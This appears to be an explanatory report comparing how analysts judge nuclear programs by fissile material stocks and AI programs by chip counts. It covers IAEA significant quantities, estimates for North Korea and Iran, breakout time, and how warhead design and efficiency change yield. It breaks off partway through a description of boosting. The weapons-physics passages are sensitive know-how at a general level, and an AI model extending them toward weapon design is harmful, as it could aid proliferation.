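# Judging Nuclear Programs by Fissile Material and AI Programs by Chip Counts

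## The comparison between fissile material and AI chips

Fissile material is plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which can sustain the chain reaction in a nuclear explosion. To judge how far a country's nuclear weapons program has come, governments and independent analysts usually start by estimating how much of this material the country has. In the last few years, analysts have begun to judge artificial intelligence (AI) programs in a similar way, by estimating how many specialized chips a company or country has. In both cases, outsiders can see the stock more easily than the skill with which the program uses it. Skill matters because a better warhead design gets more out of a kilogram of plutonium, and a better algorithm gets more out of a chip. Anyone who verifies an arms agreement, writes export controls or tries to judge a rival therefore needs to know how misleading the two counts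 are.

### Fissile material and the first bomb

When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a fissile atom such as uranium-235, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split more nuclei. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear 101* explains that this chain reaction runs slowly in a reactor to make electricity and all at once in a bomb. The two main bomb materials, highly enriched uranium and plutonium, both have to be produced. Mined uranium is nearly all uranium-238, a slightly heavier form that cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, so a state has to raise the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas repeatedly in centrifuges. *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium at 20 percent uranium-235; "weapons-grade" usually means 90 percent or more.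 Plutonium forms in a reactor's uranium fuel, and a state must then separate it chemically from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing.

Getting enough of either material is "the most significant technical hurdle" to a weapon, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first bombs, supports this. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the total through the end of 1945 at $1,890 million in the dollars of the time. Of that, $1,188 million went to Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, $390 million to Hanford, which made plutonium, and $74 million to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, rounds this to some 80 percent for the plants that made fissile material and 4 percent for the design laboratory, and suggests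 that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. He also argues that Germany failed because it never came close to an industrial program, although its physicists were not so far behind in their understanding.

The 4 percent figure shows that design cost little compared with the plants, not that it made little difference to what the material could do.

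### AI chips, training and model weights

A modern AI model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths. The numbers that set these strengths are called weights, and the trained model consists of the weights and the code to run them. During training, the developer's software passes huge quantities of text, images or other data through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. AI chips are the processors that do this work. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which can carry out very many calculations quickly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than a hundred independent experts, the first and most computationally intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions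 of dollars. Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Running the trained model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference and also requires chips.

Algorithms are the methods for arranging a network, adjusting its weights, and working through a problem once the model is in use. They can improve while the hardware stays the same. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives the example of the Transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models, whose inventors worked with about as much data and compute as had been available before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from refining models after initial training and using more compute when they run, and less from size alone.

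### The comparison as its proponents make it

The best-known statement of the analogy appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium" by licensing sales, tracking where each chip goes and stopping smugglers. They base this on the claim that an AI system's capability depends to a large extent on compute, much as the amount of fissile material affects a nuclear weapon's yield, the energy of its explosion.

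Some of the reasons given for the comparison concern how easily a government can control the input. AI chips, like enriched uranium, are made by an intricate and costly process, and they are physical objects, so a government can know where they are. Algorithms and data are "intangible" by comparison. The other reasons concern how much compute matters. Leading AI companies spend far more on it than on researchers or data. Across models, the correlation between the compute used and performance on standard tests exceeds 95 percent. The "scaling laws", which describe how models improve regularly as compute grows, have held over fifteen orders of magnitude.

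Hendrycks and colleagues' section on chips is about keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. For that purpose, it is nearly enough that chips are necessary, because a group with hardly any will not train a leading model, however clever its members are. Such a group might steal a model, which is why the same strategy also calls for guarding model weights. The analogy is less useful for the harder task of judging how capable a rival with plenty of chips has become.

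Sastry and colleagues had set out the parallel in more detail a year earlier. Uranium ore becomes a concentrate called yellowcake, which enrichment turns into low or highly enriched uranium. Similarly, raw materials become chips, and training on those chips produces a model below or above some capability threshold. Each step is slow, expensive and open to monitoring. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses the same parallel to argue for new institutions modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

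Sastry and colleagues also point out that the parallel is inexact. Chips process data much as centrifuges process uranium, so a chip corresponds to a centrifuge, a data center to an enrichment plant, and data to the material being enriched. A kilogram of plutonium goes into one warhead and stays there, whereas a chip can train one model in spring and another in autumn, and answer users' questions in between. A chip count therefore measures capacity and is closer to a count of centrifuges than to a measure of fissile material. Analysts use the number of centrifuges to estimate a state's breakout time, which is the time it needs to produce enough weapon-grade material for one weapon.

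The amount of compute a developer gets from its chips is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each, the share of that speed achieved, and the time they run. For Nvidia's H100 chip, Sastry and colleagues use a peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second and assume that developers achieve 30 percent of it. At that rate, 100,000 chips would take about 39 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a training run. With 10,000 chips, the run would take more than a year.

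### Baker's list

Baker (2023) systematically compared fissile material and AI chips before most of this debate, in an appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Baker asked whether inspectors could check that states were keeping an agreement on AI, given how they have checked nuclear ones. He found six similarities, four major differences and two points on which it was too early to say.

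| Factor | Nuclear arms control | AI | Baker's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual use | Uranium and nuclear plants also serve to make electricity | Chips and data centers also serve permitted uses | Similar |
| Sensitive information | Centrifuge, missile and bomber research; numbers and sites of weapons | Private data; AI and chip research | Similar |
| Who needs regulating | Governments and companies | Governments and companies | Similar |
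| Form of treaty | Bilateral or multilateral | Either is possible | Similar |
| Robustness | Must withstand a state's major efforts to cheat | The same | Similar |
| Accounting | Verified accounts of uranium help | Verified accounts of high-end AI chips would help | Similar |
| Perceived risk | Clear demonstrations came before the negotiations | Some risks still speculative in 2023 | Different |
| Environmental sampling | Centrifuges making weapons-grade uranium scatter telltale particles | No obvious counterpart | Different |
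| Checking the use of information technology | Inspectors have not had to do it | Inspectors may have only limited access to code, hardware or models | Different |
| Supply chain | Relatively decentralized | Highly concentrated for high-end chips | Different |
| Scale of inspection | Small enough to be affordable | Unknown | Unclear |
| Secrets inspectors must see | Not much of the valuable research | Unknown | Unclear |

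Some differences make chips harder to track than fissile material, while others make them easier. Chips leave no residue for inspectors to swab, and Sastry and colleagues add that they will be harder for border guards to detect because they are not radioactive. But so few firms can make advanced chips that a count can begin at the factory. Sastry and colleagues report that each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in the chip supply chain have only one company.

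All twelve entries in Baker's list concern verification, and accounting is the closest to the subject of this report. But confirming that a country has the number of chips it declared does not show what the country can do with them, and Baker did not need to address that question in the list.

### From a count to a capability

People who move from the count to the capability seldom write the argument out. Set down in steps, it goes like this:

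1. The input is necessary. Without it a program gets no bomb, or no advanced AI model.
2. Outsiders can count the input.
3. Capability rises with the amount of it.
4. The conversion rate, meaning how much capability a program gets from each kilogram or chip, is known or changes slowly.
5. So the count shows how capable the program is.

Critics of the analogy tend to accept that both technologies require finite physical inputs. Klyman and Piliero (2024) agree on this point in *AI and the A-bomb*, although they think the differences between the technologies outweigh the similarities. Their main objection is that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military work, since a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, and AI has no such line. This also makes chip counts a weaker guide to intentions. Weapons-grade uranium has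 few uses, so a stockpile of it is evidence of what a country intends, whereas most of the chips in a data center may be serving a chatbot.

Regulators are interested in chips because of the second premise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes the usual argument that compute is detectable because large training runs need buildings that use a lot of power, excludable because governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and quantifiable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) goes further and calls chips and data centers the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint. These are good reasons to count chips, but they don't show that inputs without such a footprint matter less.

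The 95 percent correlation is decent but limited evidence for the third premise. Correlations like this one compare models whose training compute differs by very large factors, and over such a range compute outweighs most other influences on performance. They are less useful for ranking two rivals when one has twice as many chips as the other. Newer models in such a comparison also tend to have both better algorithms and more compute, so some of the improvement that appears to come from compute probably comes from algorithms. Finally, the figure relates performance to the compute used in training, which an outsider who has counted chips still has to estimate.

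Design enters with the fourth premise. The simplest way to write the relationship is:

**capability depends on stock × conversion rate**

For a nuclear program, the stock is kilograms of fissile material, and the conversion rate reflects warhead design. For an AI program, the stock is compute, and the conversion rate reflects algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. The outcome depends on the product of stock and conversion rate, though doubling the product need not double the number of cities at risk or the score on a test. More of one factor can make up for less of the other. Suppose one developer has 100,000 chips, and a second has 50,000 of the same kind but three times the conversion rate. The product is 100,000 for the first and 150,000 for the second, so an outsider who looked only at chips would rank them in the wrong order.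 A chip count would also miss a single program's improvement if its conversion rate doubled while its chips stayed constant.

Wellerstein recounts in a reply to a reader that in the summer of 1945, after the first nuclear test, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, suggested a change to General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. The laboratory could rework the uranium in Little Boy, the bomb meant for Hiroshima, into several bombs of the Fat Man type. Groves refused because he wanted the weapon delivered as soon as possible. A foreign spy who knew exactly how much uranium the United States had that July could not have said whether it would make one bomb or several.

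The fourth premise is still in dispute for AI. In *Jensen Huang* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the enriched-uranium comparison to Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who called it "a lousy analogy". Huang's company sells the chips in question, which is a reason to discount his view somewhat, but he argued that "most of the advances in AI came out of algorithm advances" and that Chinese researchers come up with extremely smart algorithms because they are short of compute. Patel answered that any additional compute helps, and that Chinese founders themselves name compute as their bottleneck.

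Patel and Huang can both be right, because better algorithms make each chip more valuable, and more chips make better algorithms more valuable. If Chinese researchers do get unusually much out of a chip, each further chip is worth more in their hands, which was roughly Patel's worry. Huang's argument weakens the case for counting chips far more than it weakens Patel's worry, because if most progress comes from algorithms, a chip count leaves out most of what has changed. Scher argues that progress would continue through algorithms and data under a treaty that controlled only compute, so he would restrict some research as well. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objects to nuclear analogies more broadly and holds that they are misdirecting AI policy.

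Nuclear inspectors have been able to use fixed figures. For decades the IAEA has measured nuclear material in "significant quantities", amounts from which it cannot rule out the making of one explosive device. By contrast, Baker notes in a footnote, though not in his list of differences, that a treaty's compute threshold would ideally be updated as better algorithms reduce the compute that dangerous AI requires.

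## What a stock of fissile material tells an outsider

Expressing a country's fissile material in significant quantities requires an estimate of how many kilograms it has. Inspectors with regular access may know the figure to within a few percent. Published estimates of North Korea's stock of highly enriched uranium differ by a factor of more than five. Converting kilograms to weapons also requires an assumption about how much material each weapon contains, which better inspection does not improve.

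### Estimating the stock

The simplest source for the size of a stock is the state that owns it. Britain declared 21.9 tonnes of military highly enriched uranium as of March 2002, and the United States declared 95.4 tonnes of plutonium as of September 2009. Friederike Frieß and colleagues at the International Panel on Fissile Materials cite both figures in their estimates of fissile material stocks, an appendix to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). That chapter is the latest of the yearly estimates of the world's arsenals published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Several states also report their civilian plutonium to the IAEA, though China's latest report covers 2016.

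Most countries have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and they must let the IAEA check their declarations. Inspectors compare a plant's records with its reports, measure the material, take samples for analysis, and install seals and cameras. This is easier with items they can count than in a plant that dissolves tonnes of spent fuel, where the records never exactly match the measurements. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005) puts the usual discrepancy at a reprocessing plant at 0.5 to 1 percent of the plutonium that passes through. For a small plant handling 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year, that comes to 4 to 8 kg of plutonium. Some commercial plants are ten times as large, and a state could hide a diversion within the discrepancy.

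Where inspectors cannot go, analysts estimate production. For plutonium, they work from a reactor's power and operating history. For enriched uranium, they multiply the number of centrifuges by the work each does in a year, measured in separative work units, and by the number of years the plant has run. They then subtract any material the state has used up.

Each of these steps depends on knowing a plant's history. Frieß and colleagues estimate that France has 25 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for weapons, give or take 6, but they also cite a 2014 analysis that put the stock at roughly 6 to 10 tonnes, because the enrichment plant at Pierrelatte may have run for less time and with less capacity than others had assumed. Their figure for Israel, about 870 kg of plutonium, assumes that since 1997 the Dimona reactor has spent part of its time making tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen used to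 raise a weapon's yield. An outsider can see that a reactor is running without knowing which of the two materials it is making, and if Dimona made no tritium, the plutonium stock could be as high as 1,150 kg.

North Korea's newest enrichment plant shows how a picture becomes a number of warheads. According to 38 North's *North Korea's Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026), the estimate went like this:

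1. The IAEA compared photographs of Kim Jong Un visiting an enrichment plant with a building at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear site, which it had identified a year earlier as a possible centrifuge plant. The layout fitted.
2. One expert estimated from the photographs that the plant held some 4,600 centrifuges in 28 linked groups.
3. Another expert put the output of such a plant at 100 to 200 kg of highly enriched uranium a year.
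4. Dividing by the IAEA's 25 kg gave "at least four to eight weapons' worth" a year.

The twofold range in the third step is about what one would expect without knowing how productive the centrifuges are. Marvin Miller, whom Cochran quotes, assumed that one older type of centrifuge provides 5 separative work units a year and that 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium requires 5,000 units. At that rate, 4,600 centrifuges would produce 115 kg a year, and they would have to be about 1.7 times as productive to reach 200 kg. 38 North adds that some of the capacity could go to reactor fuel instead, which would reduce the output of weapons-grade uranium.

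The photographs also show only a plant that North Korea chose to show. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* cites the IAEA's observation in March 2026 that enrichment plants were running at Kangson as well as Yongbyon. There may be more plants, and they could be hard to find by satellite. Miller calculated that a centrifuge plant able to make 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year might occupy 500 square metres and draw less than 100 kilowatts.

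### The significant quantity

The 25 kg in the last step is the significant quantity for highly enriched uranium. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material at which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The 25 kg counts only the uranium-235, so it corresponds to about 28 kg of uranium at 90 percent enrichment. The significant quantity is 8 kg for plutonium and 75 kg of uranium-235 for uranium enriched below 20 percent, which would need more enrichment before it could be used in a weapon.

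The IAEA uses these numbers to plan inspections. Inspectors at a plant aim to check enough to conclude that nobody has diverted one significant quantity or more, either over an accounting period or abruptly during the year. The IAEA warns against confusing a significant quantity with a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, and says that the significant quantity allows for material lost in processing and manufacture.

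Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, complains that even good specialists describe the significant quantity as roughly the amount of material one weapon needs, while others call it the minimum. He says it is neither. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the adversary and uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure.

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, wanted to go much further. Cochran, writing for the group, recalls an earlier NRDC report which argued that the IAEA's values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were "not technically valid or defensible" and should fall by a factor of about eight. The NRDC's own estimates of the material needed for a weapon varied with its yield and the designer's technical capability, which the IAEA's values do not take into account. If the NRDC was right, a skilled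 designer could make about eighty weapons from a stock that the IAEA counts as ten significant quantities.

Defenders of the IAEA reply that these are planning figures. An advisory group of technical experts proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines, explicitly not as requirements, and they exceed the amount that ends up in a weapon because they allow for losses. Money is also a constraint. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium value would mean inspecting about twice as often, and he describes the agency as chronically underfunded.

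This is a fair defence of the IAEA's bookkeeping, but it does not really answer the NRDC's complaint. Scrap losses come nowhere near seven-eighths of a state's plutonium, so the allowance for them cannot account for a factor of eight. Calling the values "provisional" is also less convincing after almost fifty years. The best argument for the larger values is that inspectors mostly watch countries that have never built a weapon, and a first design is unlikely to use material efficiently. The eightfold cut is more persuasive for a state with experienced designers, where the IAEA's figure is a poor guide to how many weapons the material could make. Moore himself concedes that there is arguably a "hole" in the system if a weapon's worth of material can disappear without detection.

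### Dividing the stock by an assumed amount per warhead

Suppose analysts estimate that a country has 80 kg of plutonium for weapons, give or take 20 kg. Dividing 80 kg by the IAEA's 8 kg gives 10 warheads, while dividing it by the Department of Energy's 4 kg gives 20. Both divisors are public, but neither describes a real warhead.

| Assumed stock | Warheads at 8 kg each | Warheads at 4 kg each |
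|---|---|---|
| 60 kg | 7 | 15 |
| 80 kg | 10 | 20 |
| 100 kg | 12 | 25 |

The best estimate of the stock is enough for 10 or 20 warheads, depending on how much material each is assumed to need. Uncertainty about the size of the stock widens the range to between 7 and 25. The highest stock estimate is 1.67 times the lowest, and the larger amount assumed per warhead is twice the smaller, so the highest warhead count is about 3.3 times the lowest before rounding (1.67 × 2).

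The answer can be that far off only if both errors go in the same direction. If the errors are independent, an analyst can combine them on a logarithmic scale: √((ln 1.67)² + (ln 2)²) ≈ 0.86, and e<sup>0.86</sup> ≈ 2.4. This gives a more likely range of about 9 to 21 warheads. Even this range may be too narrow, because analysts may all share the same mistaken view of the designers' skill, and averaging their answers would not remove that error.

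If inspectors establish that the stock is exactly 80 kg, the range narrows to between 10 and 20 weapons. Weighing the material more carefully cannot narrow it further.

Real arsenals differ from what the significant quantity would predict by much more than a factor of two. The table below compares Frieß and colleagues' central estimates of weapons material, converted into significant quantities, with Kristensen and Korda's estimates of military warhead stockpiles. The conversion treats all the uranium as 90 percent enriched. The material estimates are for early 2025 and the warhead estimates are for January 2026.

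| Country | Highly enriched uranium (tonnes) | Plutonium (tonnes) | Significant quantities | Estimated warheads | Significant quantities per warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 672 | 88 | 35,200 | 4,400 | 8.0 |
| France | 25 | 6 | 1,650 | 290 | 5.7 |
| China | 14 | 2.9 | 870 | 620 | 1.4 |
| Pakistan | 5.5 | 0.62 | 275 | 170 | 1.6 |
| Israel | 0.3 | 0.87 | 120 | 90 | 1.3 |
| India | none | 0.73 | 91 | 190 | 0.5 |

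Ranked by fissile material, France is ahead of China and India is last of these countries. But China has about twice as many warheads as France, and India ranks fourth in warheads. Russia has dismantled many weapons and kept the material, and any government can leave some of its stock unused. Such choices, rather than differences in weapon design, explain much of the mismatch. A stock is therefore better evidence of what a country could build than of what it has built. Estimates of Russia's stock are also very uncertain. The margin of error on its uranium alone is 120 tonnes either way, or about 4,300 significant quantities, which is nearly the number of warheads in its stockpile.

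India's ratio of 0.5 is harder to explain by policy, since a country cannot put plutonium it does not have into warheads. Its weapons may contain much less than 8 kg each. It may also have fewer than the 190 warheads estimated by Kristensen and Korda, who largely count aircraft and missile launchers and assume an average of one warhead for most of them. Or India could have used some of the roughly 11 tonnes of plutonium from its power reactors, which Frieß and colleagues leave out of the weapons column because it is meant for reactor fuel. Estimates of material and launchers are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

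### North Korea's warheads

In North Korea's case both errors are large. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it had assembled around 60 warheads by January 2026 and had enough fissile material for at least 90. The Federation of American Scientists' *North Korean Nuclear Weapons, 2024* (2024), which they wrote with two colleagues, put the number assembled at around 50 and the material at enough for "up to 90". The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* also cites a figure of about 60 warheads, from the Federation in March 2026. This does not independently confirm Kristensen and Korda's figure, because they also write the Federation's estimates.

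Frieß and colleagues estimate that North Korea has about 40 kg of plutonium. They start from the 37 kg it reportedly declared in 2008, add what it is believed to have taken from its reactor in 2009, 2016 and 2018, and subtract an allowance for its six nuclear tests. Their uranium estimate is much less certain, ranging from 330 to 1,860 kg. It is based on independent estimates of enrichment capacity and possible production, extended to the start of 2025. At least one plant besides Yongbyon is believed to be running.

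That stock amounts to 12 to 67 significant quantities of uranium and 5 of plutonium, or 17 to 72 in total. Even the top of the range is below 90, and it would still be below 90 after another year of production at the highest rate that 38 North reports, which would add about 8. To reach 90 warheads, an analyst has to assume either that each warhead uses less than a significant quantity or that the stock is larger than the published range. So the 90-warhead figure probably already includes a judgment about North Korean design skill, though many readers will take it for a measure of material.

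Estimating that North Korea has 60 warheads, when it has material for 90, also requires a judgment about how much of that material it has turned into weapons. Kristensen and Korda think that nearly all the warheads are single-stage fission weapons of lower yield and only a few are thermonuclear. A different guess about the mix would change the number of warheads that a given stock could supply.

Other estimates range widely:

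- Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, spoke in April 2026 of "a few dozen warheads", as The Washington Times (2026) reported.
- President Trump said 57 in August, and a day later South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, told lawmakers that the general belief was 80 to 120, according to CNA's *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026).
- Lee Sang-kyu of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, a South Korean research body, worked from production rates and recent expansion and arrived at 127 to 150, as described in Asia News Network's *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads*.

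The estimates may disagree partly because they count different things. Lee's method measures what the factories could have supplied, so his figure is more comparable to SIPRI's 90 than to its 60. But his 150 is still more than twice the 72 significant quantities at the top of the published range. Lee assumes either that North Korea has far more uranium or that its warheads each use much less fissile material, and readers cannot tell which from the total alone.

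### Breakout time

For a country that has no nuclear weapons, outsiders usually ask how soon it could have one. The common answer is its breakout time, which is how long it would need to produce enough weapon-grade material for one weapon. For uranium, the estimate depends on how much the country has, how enriched it already is, and how many centrifuges the country can use to enrich it to weapon grade.

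The enrichment level of a stock matters more than it appears to from the percentages. Natural uranium has about 142 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 60 percent enrichment there are 0.67, and at 90 percent there are 0.11. A state with 60 percent material has therefore removed more than 99 percent of the uranium-238 it must remove to reach 90 percent, and has done most of the enrichment work.

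Breakout originally meant a state taking over an enrichment plant that had been under inspection and reconfiguring it to make weapons-grade uranium before anyone could stop it. A breakout estimate gives the length of the warning, which matters because enrichment is the stage that inspectors can watch best. Once the uranium leaves the plant, the remaining work needs no large facility, and outsiders may never find it.

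But breakout time covers only producing the material, not building a weapon. The state still has to turn the uranium into metal, shape it, make the rest of the device, and assemble it. For a missile warhead, it also has to make the device small and sturdy enough to fly. The enrichment level used as the end point is also partly a convention. Frieß and colleagues cite studies showing that uranium enriched to little more than 10 percent could make a practical weapon, and explain that designers prefer 90 percent because it keeps the mass down.

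The IAEA estimates the time needed for part of the remaining work, which it calls conversion time. It puts this at 7 to 10 days for turning plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into finished components, and one to three weeks when starting from a pure compound. Cochran checked the first figure against the uranium bomb of 1945 and concluded from the shipping dates that Los Alamos had made its last uranium components in nine days or less. The IAEA's estimates are short because it assumes that the factories exist and that the state has already practised on substitute materials and built and tested the non-nuclear parts. They also leave out transport and final assembly.

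Those assumptions suit inspectors, who want to be early. Someone trying to predict when a country will have a bomb cannot simply make them. A state can work on the non-nuclear parts before, during or after enrichment, so the total is roughly:

**time to a weapon = the longer of (breakout time + conversion time) and (time to finish the non-nuclear parts), plus assembly**

Suppose a state has a breakout time of two weeks and a conversion time of three. If it needs another year to make the non-nuclear parts, it is a little over a year from a weapon, and halving its breakout time would not shorten that. If the parts are already made, it is a little over five weeks away, and halving the breakout time saves a week. Two officials can therefore estimate "two weeks" and "a year" for the same country without disagreeing. The longer estimate is also less certain, because it depends on design work that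 outsiders can seldom see. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran restricted some of that work for this reason.

### Iran's missing stock

Until June 2025, Iran's stock was among the better measured in the world. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts the total at 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium as of 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched up to 60 percent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that and estimated the other 8 kg from Iran's information and past operating records. The 60 percent stock had grown from 274.8 kg in February.

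A stock of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent contains at most 264.5 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. This is close to the figure in Shafaq News' account of an IAEA report, which said Iran's declared uranium would be enough for "about 10 nuclear weapons" if enriched further. Because the stock was known to within 2 percent, nearly all the uncertainty in the number of weapons came from the amount of uranium-235 assumed per weapon.

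The IAEA can no longer be that precise. It withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025, after American aircraft joined the attacks, and Iran suspended cooperation in July. An agreement in September to resume inspections lasted until November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. In June 2026 inspectors visited the nuclear power plant at Bushehr, and the IAEA could confirm that the 2025 strikes had left 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities unaffected. It could also use satellite images to describe damage at Natanz, one of the main enrichment sites, and at a heavy-water plant.

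The agency could not give the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stock, or say whether Iran was still enriching. It also did not know how many centrifuges Iran had. That gap predates the war, because in February 2021 inspectors lost access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges. Early in 2026, satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its 20 and 60 percent uranium, but the images could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

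The IAEA has lost "continuity of knowledge" of the material, according to a September 2026 statement published by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service. Continuity of knowledge is the unbroken record of measurements, seals and camera footage that lets inspectors vouch for a stock between visits. Without it, they would have to measure everything again. If some material were missing, Iran could say it was under the rubble, and inspectors might find that hard to disprove. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council that same month, for the first time in twenty years (Reuters, *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

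Anyone who calculates an Iranian breakout time today has to guess at every term. The time could be short if Iran has recovered its 60 percent enriched uranium and has enough working centrifuges, but if the uranium is still buried, Iran cannot start enriching it further until it digs it out. Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the 2025 bombing began, and inspectors have never seen it. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material. Iran said it could not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

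## What weapon design adds to the same material

Suppose a country has enough fissile material for 20 warheads, each with a yield of 20 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). Its designers then find a way to make each warhead from half as much material, double its yield with the same material, or make it light enough for a missile. The stock of material is the same in each case, so an outsider who divides it by the old amount per warhead still gets 20 warheads.

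| What the new design changes | Warheads | Yield of each | What can carry them | Outsider's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 kilotons | Heavy bombers | 20 warheads |
| Half the material in each | 40 | 20 kilotons | Heavy bombers | 20 warheads |
| Twice the yield from each | 20 | 40 kilotons | Heavy bombers | 20 warheads |
| A small fraction of the weight | 20 | 20 kilotons | Missiles | 20 warheads |

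These improvements differ in value. The distance at which blast destroys buildings grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so the area destroyed grows with the yield to the power of two-thirds. Doubling a warhead's yield therefore adds about 60 percent to the area it can destroy, while doubling the number of warheads can add 100 percent. Ten 100-kiloton warheads can destroy about twice the area that a single one-megaton warhead can, with the same total energy. A warhead too heavy for any of the country's aircraft or missiles is of little military use, whatever its yield.

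### Efficiency and the ceiling on fission

If every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235 underwent fission, it would release about 17 kilotons, according to Wellerstein (2013), in *Kilotons per kilogram*. For plutonium he gives about 19. *General Principles of Nuclear Explosions*, the opening chapter of a handbook for defense planners, has 8,000 short tons of TNT per pound for either material, or about 16 kilotons per kilogram. No weapon reaches these figures, because the explosion blows the material apart and ends the chain reaction while many of the nuclei are still whole. The fraction that does undergo fission is the weapon's efficiency, so for uranium:

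**yield of a fission weapon ≈ 17 kilotons × kilograms of fissile material × fraction that undergoes fission**

A count of fissile material covers only the middle term. The two bombs dropped in August 1945, which came from the same laboratory that summer, show how much the last term can vary. Wellerstein calculates that about 1.3 percent of the uranium in Little Boy, the Hiroshima bomb, fissioned, compared with around 15 percent of the plutonium in Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb. Little Boy contained far more fissile material but yielded about 15 kilotons, compared with Fat Man's 20. An outsider who knew only how much material each bomb contained would have expected Little Boy to be much more powerful. The difference in efficiency also explains why Oppenheimer wanted to rework Little Boy's uranium into several bombs of Fat Man's type.

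The fraction of material that fissions cannot exceed one, which limits the yield of a pure-fission weapon with a given amount of material. Better design could in theory multiply the yield of the same material by at most 77 starting from Little Boy (1 ÷ 0.013) and 6.7 starting from Fat Man (1 ÷ 0.15), though real weapons fall short of these limits. Adding more material can also increase the yield, but large quantities are hard to handle because they can start a chain reaction prematurely. The largest pure-fission explosion, the American test Ivy King in November 1952, yielded 500 kilotons.

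### More weapons from the same stock

The first American designs after the war were meant to use fissile material more efficiently. *Operation SANDSTONE*, a short history from Los Alamos, describes the wartime bombs, Little Boy and Fat Man, as conservative. The laboratory had chosen them over more efficient designs because they were simpler. By 1947 the United States had decided to base its defense on atomic weapons and was having trouble producing enough fissile material for them. In the spring of 1948 it tested three new designs at Enewetak, an atoll in the Marshall Islands, with yields of 37, 49 and 18 kilotons. The largest yield was about two and a half times that of Fat Man. The smallest was slightly below Fat Man's, but such a design could still be useful if the aim was to make more bombs from the same stock.

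These designs probably explain only part of the growth of the American arsenal. The United States apparently had 13 nuclear weapons in June 1947 and about 50 a year later, according to a history of the tests from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA). Military planners thought a war with the Soviet Union might take 200. The new designs were not tested until April and May 1948, so they can hardly explain the rise from 13 to 50. DTRA attributes the much larger expansion by the end of 1949 to the new designs "coupled with" higher production of fissile material, but gives no separate figure for either.

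That is roughly what one would expect from the formula. More material and better designs multiply each other, so it makes little sense to credit the extra bombs to either one alone. But if a Soviet analyst in 1949 had a perfect count of American plutonium and uranium, and assumed that each bomb still used as much as in 1945, the analyst would have underestimated the number of American bombs.

### Boosting

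Boosting means using a little fusion fuel to make more of the fissile material in a weapon undergo fission. In fusion, light nuclei join together, which also releases energy. It happens only at extremely high temperatures, and a fission explosion is one of the few things that can produce them. The process goes like this:

1. The fissile material begins to undergo fission and heats up.
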